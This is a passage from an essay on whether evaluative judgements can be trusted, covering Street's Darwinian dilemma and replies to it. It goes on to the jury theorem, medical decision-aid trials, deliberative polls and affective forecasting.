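We might prefer to say that things are good independently of anyone's responses. We would then need to explain why our judgements match what is good. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that realists have no acceptable explanation. By a realist she means someone who thinks that some evaluative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including desires, approvals and the judgements we would make after reflection. Railton's account of a person's good isn't realist in this sense, because if Ann's informed self stopped wanting a long life for her, a long life would stop being part of her good.

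Street starts from the premise that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. People nearly everywhere think that their children's survival matters, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they have reason to help those who have helped them. They could have thought the opposite, but creatures who saw family ties as a reason to attack would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help others who have groomed them or shared food. Street thinks selection worked on simple tendencies to feel that something calls for a response, rather than on fully formed moral beliefs, and that these tendencies then influenced what people came to believe. If we had evolved more like lions, males might often feel that they ought to kill another male's offspring, and our considered moral views would probably be very different.

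She admits that this is speculative, and that culture and reflection have also influenced people's values. Isserow notes in *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism* that critics generally accept the evolutionary story and argue about what follows from it.

The realist now has to say whether this influence had any relation to the independent truths about value. If it had none, most of our evaluative judgements are probably wrong. There are a vast number of possible sets of values, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the values that helped our ancestors reproduce also happened to be true. Street compares forming values this way to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck.

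One reply is that people can correct their values by reflecting on them. Street answers that people can assess some of their values only by relying on others. If selection distorted the values they started with, it also distorted the ones they use to check them. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, similarly argues that moral reflection depends on a prior, evolved grasp of moral properties. Reflection can still expose contradictions and factual mistakes. Someone who learns that a despised group feels pain just as she does may stop mistreating them, but only because she already thinks that pain matters.

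Realists can instead say that selection favoured people who grasped the truth about values. Street calls this the *tracking account*. She prefers the *adaptive link account*, on which evaluative tendencies spread because they led people to respond to situations in useful ways, whether or not anything was truly good. For example, on the tracking account, parents value their children because children's lives really are valuable, and ancestors who recognised this had more descendants. On the adaptive link account, ancestors who valued their children fed and protected them, so more of those children survived. This second explanation works whether or not children's lives have any value beyond what parents place on them.

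Street gives three reasons for preferring the adaptive link account. It is simpler, because it doesn't need independent truths about value. It is also clearer, because realists have to say how grasping a truth about value helped, over and above the behaviour it led to. Noticing a fire or a predator helps an animal survive, but not every truth is worth noticing. An animal that could detect very low-frequency electromagnetic waves would spend energy on an ability that didn't help it survive. Finally, the adaptive link account explains more. It explains why nobody thinks an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it. It also explains why people are inclined to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, which many people now think is mistaken. An account that explains attitudes by their truth can't explain widespread false ones.

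Some realists identify goodness with ordinary natural facts, perhaps facts about health or suffering, which selection could well have equipped people to notice. Street replies that we would still have to discover *which* natural facts goodness consists in, and could do so only by relying on the values that selection gave us. Other realists suggest that grasping values is a by-product of some other ability, as astrophysics is. Astrophysics didn't help our ancestors survive, but it grew out of basic abilities to learn about the physical world, which did. Realists would need to posit a similarly basic ability to learn about values, and then explain where it came from.

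Street's case against tracking is strongest where selection could act only on behaviour, as seems true of parental care. Some philosophers think she dismisses tracking too quickly. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to tracking all fail, and that realists can therefore resist the dilemma. Most of the replies below instead accept that selection didn't favour true values as such.

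### Explaining the match through a third factor

Selection could have made our values match the truth without favouring values for being true, if something else is connected with both our values and the truth. Enoch, for example, assumes that survival is good. Selection led people to value what helps them survive, and if survival is good, many of the things they value will be good as well. Erik Wielenberg, in *On the Evolutionary Debunking of Morality* (2010), made a similar argument about rights. If certain mental capacities give a creature rights, and a creature needs those capacities to believe it has rights, then any creature that believes it has rights is correct.

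Skarsaune develops a version based on pleasure and pain in *Darwin and Moral Realism*. Selection made people enjoy nourishing food, sex, social standing and their children's welfare, because those who enjoyed such things pursued them harder and left more offspring. People also tend to judge that what they enjoy is good. If pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, then by making these things pleasant, selection both made them good and led people to think them good. Skarsaune calls this a "pre-established harmony". Given that pleasure is good, almost anything that selection led people to value in this way would be good too, although selection didn't make pleasure itself good.

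The usual objection is that this assumes what it has to prove, since people believe that pleasure is good partly because of the same evolutionary history. Skarsaune tries to avoid this by considering both possibilities. If pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, realists can explain why our evaluative beliefs match the facts. If not, most of those beliefs are probably false, but that would be true whatever we said about evolution, and realists were already committed to it. So the dilemma gives realists no new reason to worry in either case.

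Skarsaune's argument shows that realism and evolution are compatible, which Street denied, but not that our values are correct. Creatures that evolved more like ants might care about their colony's growth but hardly at all about their own lives. One of their philosophers could argue that if the colony's growth is good, selection led them to value what is good, and if it isn't, they were wrong anyway. That argument would be just as sound as Skarsaune's, yet their values conflict with ours. So we can't tell who is right from the form of the argument, and we have to rely on our confidence that pleasure and pain matter.

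Explaining how eyesight works is similarly circular, because we learned about light and retinas partly by looking at them. But if our theory of vision were badly wrong, we would probably find out when a camera built on it didn't work. It is hard to think of a comparable test that would reveal a mistake about whether pleasure is good.

Street also disputes the starting point. She thinks pain is bad only because of how creatures respond to it. Some patients report that after certain drugs or operations they feel the same sensation but it no longer bothers them. If a patient came to enjoy the sensation, it would be implausible that it still gave him a reason to get rid of it. If we instead call the sensation a pain only when it bothers him, its badness depends on his attitude. Skarsaune replies that realists never denied this. Philosophers such as Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit let goodness depend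 on people's feelings, and deny only that it depends on their beliefs or judgements. This reply seems fair, because a realist can hold that a knee operation is bad for the patient partly because it hurts, and that this would be true even if she had persuaded herself that pain was good for her.

Skarsaune accepts that pleasure and pain don't account for everything. Selection may also have inclined people to return favours and injuries, to admire altruism and to neglect outsiders. He thinks these tendencies influence considered beliefs less, since Christian ethics rejects revenge, Nietzsche rejected altruism and most people Skarsaune knows reject the neglect of outsiders. On his account, our judgements should therefore be fairly reliable about nourishment, health and social standing, and less so about what we owe to strangers. If so, the patient has more reason to trust her view that walking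 without pain would be good for her than her view that she deserves to jump the queue.

### What a debunker may assume, and what reliability requires

People who use evolution to undermine confidence in our values are often called debunkers. In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* (2014), Katia Vavova asks what they may assume about value. If they may assume nothing, they can't show that selection gave us mistaken values, because we have no idea which values are correct. In Street's example, we can't say that a boat has missed Bermuda without some idea of where Bermuda is. If they may assume something, such as that pain is bad and that children's lives matter, we can compare our values with those assumptions, and many of our values look correct.

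Street can reply that most of our values are probably right, but that realists can't explain why. However, her claim that a match would be an extraordinary coincidence relies on treating many different sets of values as serious candidates for the truth. Someone who is confident that torture is bad need not agree that it might just as easily have been good. Vavova's point is therefore a strong defence against scepticism, though it doesn't give realists an explanation of why our values match the truth.

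Realists also point out that people rely on judgements about reasons for *belief*, which evolution presumably influenced too. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes the common response that if Street's argument defeats realism about reasons for action, it must also defeat realism about reasons for belief, which many people would find absurd. Street suspects that her argument extends that far and accepts the result. Anyone who finds it absurd has some reason to suspect a mistake in her argument, though this doesn't show where the mistake is.

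Justin Clarke-Doane, in *Morality and Mathematics* (2020), asks instead what it would take for our moral beliefs to be unreliable. They might be insensitive, meaning that we would have held them even if they had been false, or unsafe, meaning that we could easily have formed different beliefs that were false. Many philosophers think that basic moral truths couldn't have been otherwise. If so, there is no possible situation in which pain is fine and we still think it bad, so no such situation can show that the belief is insensitive. If selection strongly favoured that belief, we couldn't easily have thought anything else. So if the belief is true, its evolutionary origin may make it safer.

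This argument works much better for some beliefs than for others. Parents could hardly have evolved to be indifferent to their babies, but views about how to treat foreigners have varied a great deal and could easily have been different. Basic principles also differ from judgements about particular things. Even if "pain is bad" couldn't have been false, "this operation is good for the patient" could have been, depending on how her blood clots. We can ask whether she would have changed her mind if the operation had been dangerous, and the answer doesn't depend on what Street or her opponents think about evolution. The dilemma challenges the values she brings to the decision, such as her view that it is good to stay alive, but it gives her no special reason to doubt her ability to apply them.

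### Williamson and the ordinary kind of knowledge

Timothy Williamson thinks the debate exaggerates how unusual values are. *Good as usual* (2025) argues that norms and values are similar to other features of reality and that people can know about them in similar ways. He had already written, in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism* (2021), that the objections to moral realism seemed to him much weaker than philosophers usually suppose. In a 2022 article, he emphasised people's capacity to recognise instances of moral properties. Most of us can recognise a bully without a definition of bullying, just as we can recognise an oak without knowing any botany. We also make mistakes about trees, and nobody concludes that we know nothing about them. If moral knowledge is ordinary knowledge, it should have to meet the same standard.

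This comparison shifts the burden of proof but doesn't fully answer Street's challenge. We can explain well how light travels from an oak to a person's eye, and we can explain how she perceives a bully's behaviour in the same way. But Street wants an explanation of why she is right to think badly of that behaviour. Williamson could reply that a capacity may give us knowledge before anyone can explain how it works, as eyesight did for thousands of years.

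*Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (Clarke-Doane, 2026) discusses Williamson's reply to a different argument in Street's paper. Street imagines two communities whose attitudes have led them to use "good" for different natural properties, and says that no standard independent of their attitudes determines whose use is better. Williamson answers that both communities may still be stating truths that don't depend on anyone's mind, even if they aren't talking about the same thing. He adds that they can disagree about which property is more *natural*, meaning that it marks a more genuine division in the world, as "gold" does compared with "gold or found on a Tuesday".

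Clarke-Doane agrees with all of this and thinks it makes realism easy to establish, but he doubts that it gives realists what they wanted. Suppose that in some emergency we ought to kill one person to save five. The other community has a different notion, which he calls ought-twin, and we ought-twin *not* to kill the person. Somebody who knew both facts would still have to decide whether to kill. Being told that we *ought* to follow "ought" doesn't help, because we also ought-twin to follow "ought-twin".

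Clarke-Doane argues that calling our property the more natural one doesn't help either. In an example he borrows from Matti Eklund, two communities have different notions of "tasty". One notion might be more natural because the foods its users like all contain the same chemical element, but that wouldn't mean its users have better taste. If we deny that the other property exists, we still have to decide whether to consult our own. Clarke-Doane even doubts that we need evaluative knowledge to decide. Someone who knows that a child is drowning and that she can save him can jump in without first establishing that it would be good to do so.

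If Clarke-Doane is right, knowing that something is good doesn't by itself settle what to do, which is mainly a problem for realists who expected it to. When the patient says the operation would be good but wonders whether to have it, she is far more likely to be frightened, or unsure that it really is good, than to be using an alternative concept. His argument also leaves open how often people judge correctly. The two communities could each judge perfectly by their own standard and still act in opposite ways, so judging accurately what is "good" is valuable to someone only if she cares about what the word refers to.

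### Mistakes that everyone shares

On a full-information account, everyone can be wrong at once. Suppose a town's water contains a tasteless poison that nobody can detect. The residents all think their water is good, but they are mistaken, even if they never find out, because they would reject it if they knew about the poison. The account does rule out a mistake that would survive full information and faultless reasoning.

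Street's own approach has a similar consequence. Her example of a view that escapes her dilemma is that a person has a reason to do something if their judgement that they have that reason would survive in *reflective equilibrium*, the state in which all their evaluative judgements fit together as well as possible. On this view, someone who thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment is wrong if that judgement would not survive, and a whole society could make this mistake for centuries. But if the judgement would survive for everyone, no one would be mistaken in holding it.

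This may not be an advantage over realism. Tropman (2014) concludes in *Evolutionary debunking arguments* that such arguments don't favour *constructivism*, the family of views that includes Street's example, and that constructivists may have more trouble explaining moral knowledge than realists do. Nobody has finished the process of reflection, so people still need grounds for thinking that today's judgements would survive it.

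If realism is true, everyone could finish reflecting, know every ordinary fact, hold perfectly consistent values and still be wrong about what matters. They couldn't discover the mistake, because any argument against it would have to start from values they already hold. Skarsaune's argument narrows this possibility but doesn't remove it. If pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, people can't be wrong about most of what matters in food and health, but they could all be wrong about what they owe to strangers. A realist who follows Williamson can add that people can have knowledge even though universal error is possible, just as they can know where they left their keys without being able to prove that the physical world isn't an illusion.

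The disagreement therefore concerns errors that no further information could reveal. On all these views, a patient who wants to live but doesn't know she has a clotting disorder makes an ordinary mistake when she calls the operation good, and a blood test is enough to correct it.

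## How experience, other people and new information correct judgement

Most decisions can't be checked with anything like a blood test, and even a blood test corrects a patient's mistake only if someone thinks to order it. People can still get past a first impression by seeing how earlier choices turned out, asking other people, and arguing. Each of these can bring a judgement closer to the one a person would make with fuller information, but only under certain conditions. Experience helps when results arrive soon and people can trace them to the choice. Asking many people helps when their mistakes are at least partly independent. Argument helps when someone involved wants to find the mistake.

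### Seeing how things turn out

Someone who buys lunch near her office finds out every day whether she chose well. Suppose she tries ten cafés that look good from the street, and three turn out to be bad. She stops going to those three, and from then on nearly all her lunches are good, although she is no better at judging a café from outside. Railton's traveller came to want clear drinks by similar trial and error.

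Trial and error corrects mistakes about things people judge to be good much better than mistakes about things they reject. Someone who chooses cafés by their appearance discovers which of the good-looking ones are bad, because she eats in them. But she never goes into the café with the peeling sign, so she won't find out if it serves the best soup in town.

Knee surgery gives her far less to learn from. She will have the operation once or twice in her life, and it may take a year before she can tell whether it worked. Even when a result comes quickly, she may not know what caused it. Pain from a worn knee comes and goes, and people tend to look for treatment when it is at its worst, which means many would feel better a month later whatever they did. A patient who buys a copper bracelet in her worst week will probably credit it for any improvement. To find out whether it helped, she would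 need to know how she would have felt without it. She can't learn that from her own experience, though a trial with a comparison group can estimate it.

Results can also match a judgement because the judgement caused them. The psychologist Robin Hogarth used the physician Lewis Thomas's story of a doctor in a New York hospital early in the twentieth century who was famous for spotting typhoid before patients had clear symptoms. The doctor felt patients' tongues to make his diagnosis, and he infected them by going from bed to bed without washing his hands. They fell ill a week or two later, as he had predicted. The results came promptly and nearly always confirmed his diagnosis, so he grew more confident in a method that was harming people.

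A surgeon who has replaced two thousand knees has repeated experience of the operation, which her patients lack. She sees within weeks whether a wound has healed, so we can expect her to be good at judging that. But she may never hear whether a patient was glad of the operation five years later, especially if disappointed patients go to another hospital. Her experience therefore makes her a better judge of whether the operation will go well than of whether it will be worth having.

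### Asking more people

The patient can learn from other people's experience by asking them. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how much this could help, in what is now called the jury theorem. The theorem assumes that several judges answer the same yes-or-no question, that each has the same probability of being right, and that their errors are independent, meaning that one judge's mistake makes no other judge's mistake more likely.

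Take three judges who are each right with probability 0.6. The chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.432, because any one of the three could be the one who is wrong. So the majority is right with probability 0.648, which is slightly better than one judge alone. For any odd number of judges n, each right with probability p, we add up the chances of every result in which more than half are right:

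P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here k is the number of judges who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of n. If each judge has a 0.6 chance of being right, the majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 judges and about 98% of the time with 101. Larger groups do better because the share of judges who are right varies less by chance. Among 101 judges, we expect about 61 to be right, and the number usually varies by about five either way, so it rarely falls below the 51 needed for a majority. Among 11 judges, we expect six or seven to be right, and two fewer is enough to lose the majority.

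The same arithmetic makes a majority less reliable than a single judge when each judge is more often wrong than right. If each judge is right with probability 0.4, a majority of 11 judges is right about 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2% of the time. So if nearly everyone thinks an operation is much better than it is, the patient is more likely to be misled by asking a hundred people than by asking one.

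Independence matters just as much. Suppose all her advisers simply repeat the same hospital leaflet, which is right 60% of the time. The majority is then also right 60% of the time, whether there are 11 advisers, 101 or a million. Now suppose the advisers do some thinking of their own. The leaflet is sound 75% of the time, and when it is, each adviser independently has an 80% chance of being right. When it is misleading, they are all wrong. Each adviser is still right 60% of the time overall, because 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

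| Number of judges | Independent, each right 60% of the time | Same leaflet, each right 60% of the time | Independent, each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 74% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% | 2% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 75% | under 0.1% |

With 11 advisers, the shared leaflet makes almost no difference to how often the majority is right. Adding more advisers after that hardly helps, because the leaflet still misleads everybody one time in four. Agreement also becomes a poor sign of truth. In this example, if all 11 advisers agree, they are wrong about four times in five, because they seldom all agree unless the leaflet has misled them. Real sources of error are rarely this simple, but the patient can't tell from agreement alone whether her advisers reached the same conclusion separately or all got it from the same place.

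A similar limit applies when people average their estimates, such as how many weeks the patient will need to recover. If the estimates are unbiased and equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.2, then the average of 11 estimates is less accurate than the average of four independent ones. Adding more estimates never makes the average more accurate than that of five independent ones. The patient would probably learn more from one surgeon who trained elsewhere than from ten more friends who had read the leaflet.

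*Uninformed Votes* (1996), by the political scientist Larry Bartels, examines whether voters' errors cancel out, using surveys from the six American presidential elections between 1972 and 1992. Bartels estimated the votes of well-informed people with various social characteristics, then used these estimates to calculate how less informed people with the same characteristics would have voted if they had known as much. On average, a voter's probability of supporting a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from the estimate for a fully informed version of that voter. If those errors had been independent, they would have almost vanished in an electorate of millions. Many did cancel, but sitting presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better. We should expect this if uninformed voters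 share some sources of error, such as knowing the president's name and little about the challenger.

To make his estimates, Bartels assumed that people who learned more would vote like the well-informed people they resemble. But two women of the same age, income and religion may care about different things, and that may be why only one of them follows politics. His method would count any resulting difference in their votes as an effect of information. Scott Althaus, who made similar estimates for opinions about policy, had to make much the same assumption.

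### Arguing with someone who disagrees

When a group votes, it can lose information that only one member has. Suppose the patient asks 11 friends about the operation, and 10 think she should have it. The eleventh remembers that the patient's mother and sister both had blood clots. In a vote, that friend loses ten to one. If the friends talk to each other, she can raise the risk just by asking whether anyone has tested the patient's blood. Discussion can therefore correct a group in which most people are wrong, while adding more voters like the other ten can't.

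Correction works only if somebody looks for the fault, and people are bad at looking for faults in what they already believe. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes research by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who found that political partisans argue against evidence they dislike and accept supporting evidence uncritically. It also draws on the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who distinguished reasoning towards a conclusion one wants from reasoning that aims to be accurate. Kunda concluded that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to justify their judgement to others, or when it will affect somebody's life. An opponent helps because the speaker has to answer her and because she wants to find the weak point that the speaker would rather overlook. Some proposals for supervising AI systems use the same idea and have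 one system look for faults in another's answer.

Discussion can make people's judgement worse if nobody disagrees. According to Cass Sunstein's "law of group polarization", like-minded people tend to become more extreme when they talk, because they hear mostly arguments for one side and compare themselves with others who share their view. If the patient's friends all adore her surgeon, discussing the surgeon may make them more certain without teaching them anything.

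Discussion makes people's judgements less independent. Once a confident speaker has persuaded the rest of a group, their agreement may be little better as evidence than her opinion alone. A group can keep some of the benefits of both discussion and independent judgement by having everyone write down a judgement before the discussion and another, in private, afterwards.

### What patients choose when they know more

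Researchers can test how information affects patients' decisions by giving them a *patient decision aid*, a pamphlet, video or website that explains a medical decision, describes the benefits and harms of each option, and helps people work out what matters most to them. In a typical trial, researchers randomly assign some patients to an aid and others to usual care, which may mean general information or nothing extra, so any systematic difference between the groups should come from the aid.

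*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) is the latest review from Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence. It covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions, and nine of the trials were about joint replacement. People who used an aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests and were nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. The reviewers rated the evidence for both results as high-certainty.

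The extra knowledge changed people's choices for some decisions but not others. In the previous edition of the review, Stacey, Légaré and colleagues (2017) found that decision aids reduced the number of men choosing a blood test for prostate cancer by about 12%. They increased the number of people starting new diabetes medicines by about 65%, though this figure comes from only 447 people in four trials. For most other tests and screening, the aids made no difference to people's choices.

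Early trials suggested that better-informed patients would choose less surgery. The estimated reduction in major elective surgery was 21% in the 2014 edition, from 15 trials, and 14% in the 2017 edition, from 18 trials, with a margin of error that just reached no effect. Cheng, Bansback and colleagues later reviewed 58 trials with 14,981 adults in *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries* and estimated a reduction of only 3%, with a range from 10% fewer operations to 4% more. These reviews cover different sets of trials, so the three figures don't establish a steady decline, but the largest review gives little reason to think that decision aids change the overall number of operations.

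The patients learned more, and about as many still chose surgery, which fits the earlier suggestion that most of what a patient doesn't know wouldn't change her mind. But we can't conclude that few patients changed their minds. If ten patients decide against surgery after reading about infections, and ten others decide in favour after reading how well people walk afterwards, the total stays the same although 20 people made a different choice. Cheng and colleagues also found that the effect on choices varied with the type of surgery, which an overall average would partly hide.

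According to the 2024 review, people who used a decision aid were 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values, with a plausible range from 1.44 to 2.13. That is roughly one extra person in every six. Confidence in this result is only moderate. *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health*, Cochrane's plain-language summary, gives as one reason that few of the trials measured it (21 of 209).

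The way researchers measure a match also makes the result look more impressive than it may be. *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?* (Reder and Kolip, 2017) reports a trial among 7,400 women aged 50 in Germany. Its main measure, "informed choice", combined what a woman knew, her attitude to screening, and what she intended to do or did. On this sort of measure, a woman who likes the idea of screening and books an appointment, but does badly on the knowledge test, has not made an informed choice. If she then reads a booklet, passes the test and keeps the appointment, she has made one, although she hasn't changed her mind about screening. A rise in this measure can therefore come partly or even wholly from the rise in knowledge.

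Some researchers have separately tested ways to help patients weigh what they know. *Clarifying Values*, a review of 43 methods for helping patients work out what matters to them, found that these methods reduced the share of choices that conflicted with patients' own values by four percentage points. Methods that had patients score each option on several criteria did best. This modest gain could mean that most patients were already weighing what they knew sensibly, or that these exercises seldom reveal when they aren't.

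Regret is the closest measure in these trials of whether patients still endorse their choice. Across 22 trials with 3,707 participants, the 2024 review found no difference in regret between people who used an aid and people who didn't. If uninformed choices were usually bad, we might expect informing people to reduce regret. But patients may regret a good decision that turned out badly, or make peace with a poor one because they can't undo it. They also rarely learn how the other option would have gone. So this result is only mildly reassuring about ordinary medical choices.

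Every decision aid also leaves things out. A booklet on knee replacement can report the average risk of infection, but it won't mention a particular patient's undiagnosed clotting disorder. Someone has to choose what to include, and Cheng and colleagues found that 33 of the 58 aids they assessed gave incomplete information about whether anyone impartial had reviewed them. The trials measure how patients respond to the facts a designer thought important, and a fact the designer missed might have changed more minds than all the facts included.

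### What voters think after a weekend of discussion

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed the *deliberative poll* to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had time to consider it properly. Researchers survey a random sample of citizens, bring them together to question experts and discuss the issue with people who disagree with them, and then survey them again. Ideally they also survey a control group that doesn't attend.

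Fishkin, Siu and colleagues report that in September 2019, 526 registered American voters gathered in Dallas for a long weekend called America in One Room. All but three stayed to the end, and a control group of 844 answered essentially the same questionnaires at home. The participants considered 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They read briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal, talked in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned experts with opposing views. They rated each proposal privately from 0 (strong opposition) to 10 (strong support), and nobody voted by show of hands, which reduced the pressure to go along with the group.

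The researchers classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised because many Democrats and Republicans had begun at opposite ends of the scale. By Sunday, the two parties' average ratings had moved significantly closer on 20 of these. The share of Republicans who wanted to admit fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. Republican support rose from 36% to 61% for continuing a programme that protects people brought to the country illegally as children. The control group hardly changed its views on these issues.

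People in a group can move closer together without getting closer to the right answer. If a proposal deserves a 9 and the group's average is 5, someone who rated it 8 gets further from the right answer by drifting towards the average. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) separates three kinds of change in deliberative polls: whether people moved relative to each other, whether the group's views became more or less spread out, and whether people with extreme views softened them. None of these measures alone would show whether anyone's judgement had improved.

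In Dallas, at least, both parties' average ratings of the proposal to admit fewer refugees fell, from 7.05 to 4.72 among Republicans and from 3.30 to 2.39 among Democrats. If the two sides had only moved towards each other, the Democratic rating would have risen, so something people heard seems to have lowered both parties' opinion of the proposal. On a Green New Deal of large investments in infrastructure and renewable energy, the parties moved slightly further apart, although the shift was too small to rule out chance.

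A smaller, more recent poll followed the same pattern. In June 2025, 175 Pennsylvania voters met in Philadelphia while 502 others served as a control group, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2025), which ran the event. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that participants answered the same 65 questions before and after, in a "very controlled environment" unlike anything most voters experience. *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides, Reduce Polarization*, the lab's announcement, reports shifts in opinion on issues from immigration to health care. With only 175 people, even a perfectly random sample has a margin of error of about seven points either way for a figure near 50%, and the margin is wider for members of a single party. The event therefore adds some support to the earlier finding that opinions move, but it is less useful for measuring how far.

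### Whether people changed their facts or their values

Two people can disagree about a policy because they hold different beliefs about its effects or because they care about different things. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) gives Fishkin's account of two of the largest shifts in opinion in Dallas. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Many of these Republicans had worried that undocumented immigrants paid no taxes and might commit crimes, but learned that they pay a good deal of tax and have low crime rates. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from 62% to 21% after they learned what it would cost.

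On this account, both groups mainly corrected their facts. A Republican who wanted immigrants to pay taxes and obey the law could still want this on Sunday, but change her mind about the policy because she now thought immigrants did both. This kind of correction would be the easiest to reconcile with the fuller-information standard.

But other evidence suggests that facts were not the only reason people changed their minds. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues note that when researchers have tested the parts of a deliberative poll separately, people who only received the information changed their opinions little or not at all. Perhaps they only skimmed it, while people who also discussed it took in more of the facts. But discussion may also have changed what participants cared about. They came to feel warmer towards the other party over the weekend, and someone who has spent three days getting to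 know people unlike herself may start to give their interests more weight.

Researchers could separate these explanations by asking conditional questions. On Thursday, they could ask a participant whether she would still support sending immigrants home *if* they paid taxes and rarely committed crimes. If she says no, then drops her support on Sunday after learning that they do, her values needn't have changed. If she says yes but opposes the policy on Sunday, those facts alone can't explain the change. She may have learned some other fact or come to care about something new. Ratings of the policy alone can't distinguish these cases.

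Organisers also influence which facts people hear. In Dallas, an advisory committee with differing views checked the briefing materials for balance, and participants could send extra questions to neutral fact-checkers. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. These safeguards work well against an organiser who favours one party, but less well against an omission that both parties share. If neither Republicans nor Democrats mention some drawback of a policy, materials that fairly represent both sides may leave it out too, and participants would have no way of noticing the omission. As with the patient's leaflet, hundreds of people would then share one source of error.

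### When the later judgement changes back

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed the participants again in July 2020, ten months after the weekend. They combined the answers on the 26 polarised proposals into scores from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Issue | Before the weekend | End of the weekend | July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
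| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |

On immigration, foreign policy and the economy, people's views had moved most of the way back to where they started. The average stayed close to its level at the end of the weekend only on health care. When the researchers adjusted for changes in the control group over the same months, the lasting effects on policy views seemed to disappear.

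In October 2020, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 points, while the control group favoured him by about 4. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this difference to a "civic awakening" that led participants to follow politics more closely. But some of the gap probably existed before the weekend, when participants already held somewhat more liberal views than the control group and fewer of them were Republicans. Even after the researchers accounted for starting views and party in a statistical model, participants near the middle of the policy scale were more likely to choose Biden than the model predicted. This suggests that the weekend had some effect, but it can't show that participants made a better choice.

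Fishkin and colleagues say that the return to earlier views doesn't undermine the poll's main purpose, which is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. By July, participants had forgotten some of what they learned and had lived through months of one-sided campaigning, which is a good reason to prefer the verdict they gave in Dallas. But a critic could prefer the later verdict, because participants had left the friendly atmosphere of the weekend and had time to think of objections that nobody raised there. The same people gave both verdicts, and they weren't fully informed either time.

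Finding out what participants knew and which arguments they remembered at each stage would help more than asking which verdict they now endorse, because their answer would be a third judgement that might also be mistaken. If a Republican went back to wanting immigrants sent home because she had forgotten what she learned about taxes and crime, her verdict in Dallas was better informed. If she remembered it all and had since learned of a drawback that the briefing materials left out, she had good reason to change her mind again.

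## Errors people make when nobody is misleading them

The voters in Dallas and the patients with decision aids had fairly balanced information, and nobody was trying to trick them. People in that position still make mistakes, and in some cases most of them err in the same direction. A patient may expect a new knee to change her life more than it will. She may also accept an operation if her surgeon says it succeeds nine times in ten, but refuse it if he says it fails one time in ten. The larger these errors are, the less we should trust her judgement.

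### Predicting how something will feel

When the patient calls her operation good, she is partly predicting how she will feel afterwards. Psychologists call such predictions *affective forecasts*. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who did much of the early research on them, argued that people tend to overestimate how strongly and how long future events will affect their feelings. They called this the *impact bias*.

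One cause is *focalism*, thinking too much about a single event and too little about everything else that will be going on. If the patient imagines next spring with a new knee, she pictures herself on a hill. But she will also have a leaking roof and a dull job, and on most days she won't think about her knee. In a study by Wilson and colleagues, college football fans overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness, largely because they overestimated how much they would think about the game. When they first considered what else would be on their minds, they still overestimated the effect, but by less.

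People also neglect *adaptation*. They don't foresee how quickly they will get used to good and bad events, partly by finding ways to cope. A patient who dreads walking with a stick may imagine her first day with it and assume every later day will feel the same.

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* that the usual experiments exaggerate the bias. Researchers typically ask people to imagine an event, such as a certain candidate winning an election, and to predict how happy they will feel in general. After the election, they ask people how happy they feel in general, without mentioning the result. Someone who has just imagined the victory may think the first question asks how she will feel when she thinks about it, so her prediction and her later report would be about different feelings.

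To test this, the researchers questioned students before and after the 2008 American presidential election. They asked some about their feelings in general and others about their feelings towards the result. They also ran a similar study on exam grades. Students predicted their feelings about the event accurately. They overestimated only when they predicted their general feelings and later reported them with no mention of the event. Most participants had misread the general question, and a clearer question reduced the overestimation.

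Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that the meta-analysis by Levine and colleagues had left out many contrary results and misclassified others. Levine and colleagues answered that the pattern stayed the same after they made the exclusions and changes their critics recommended.

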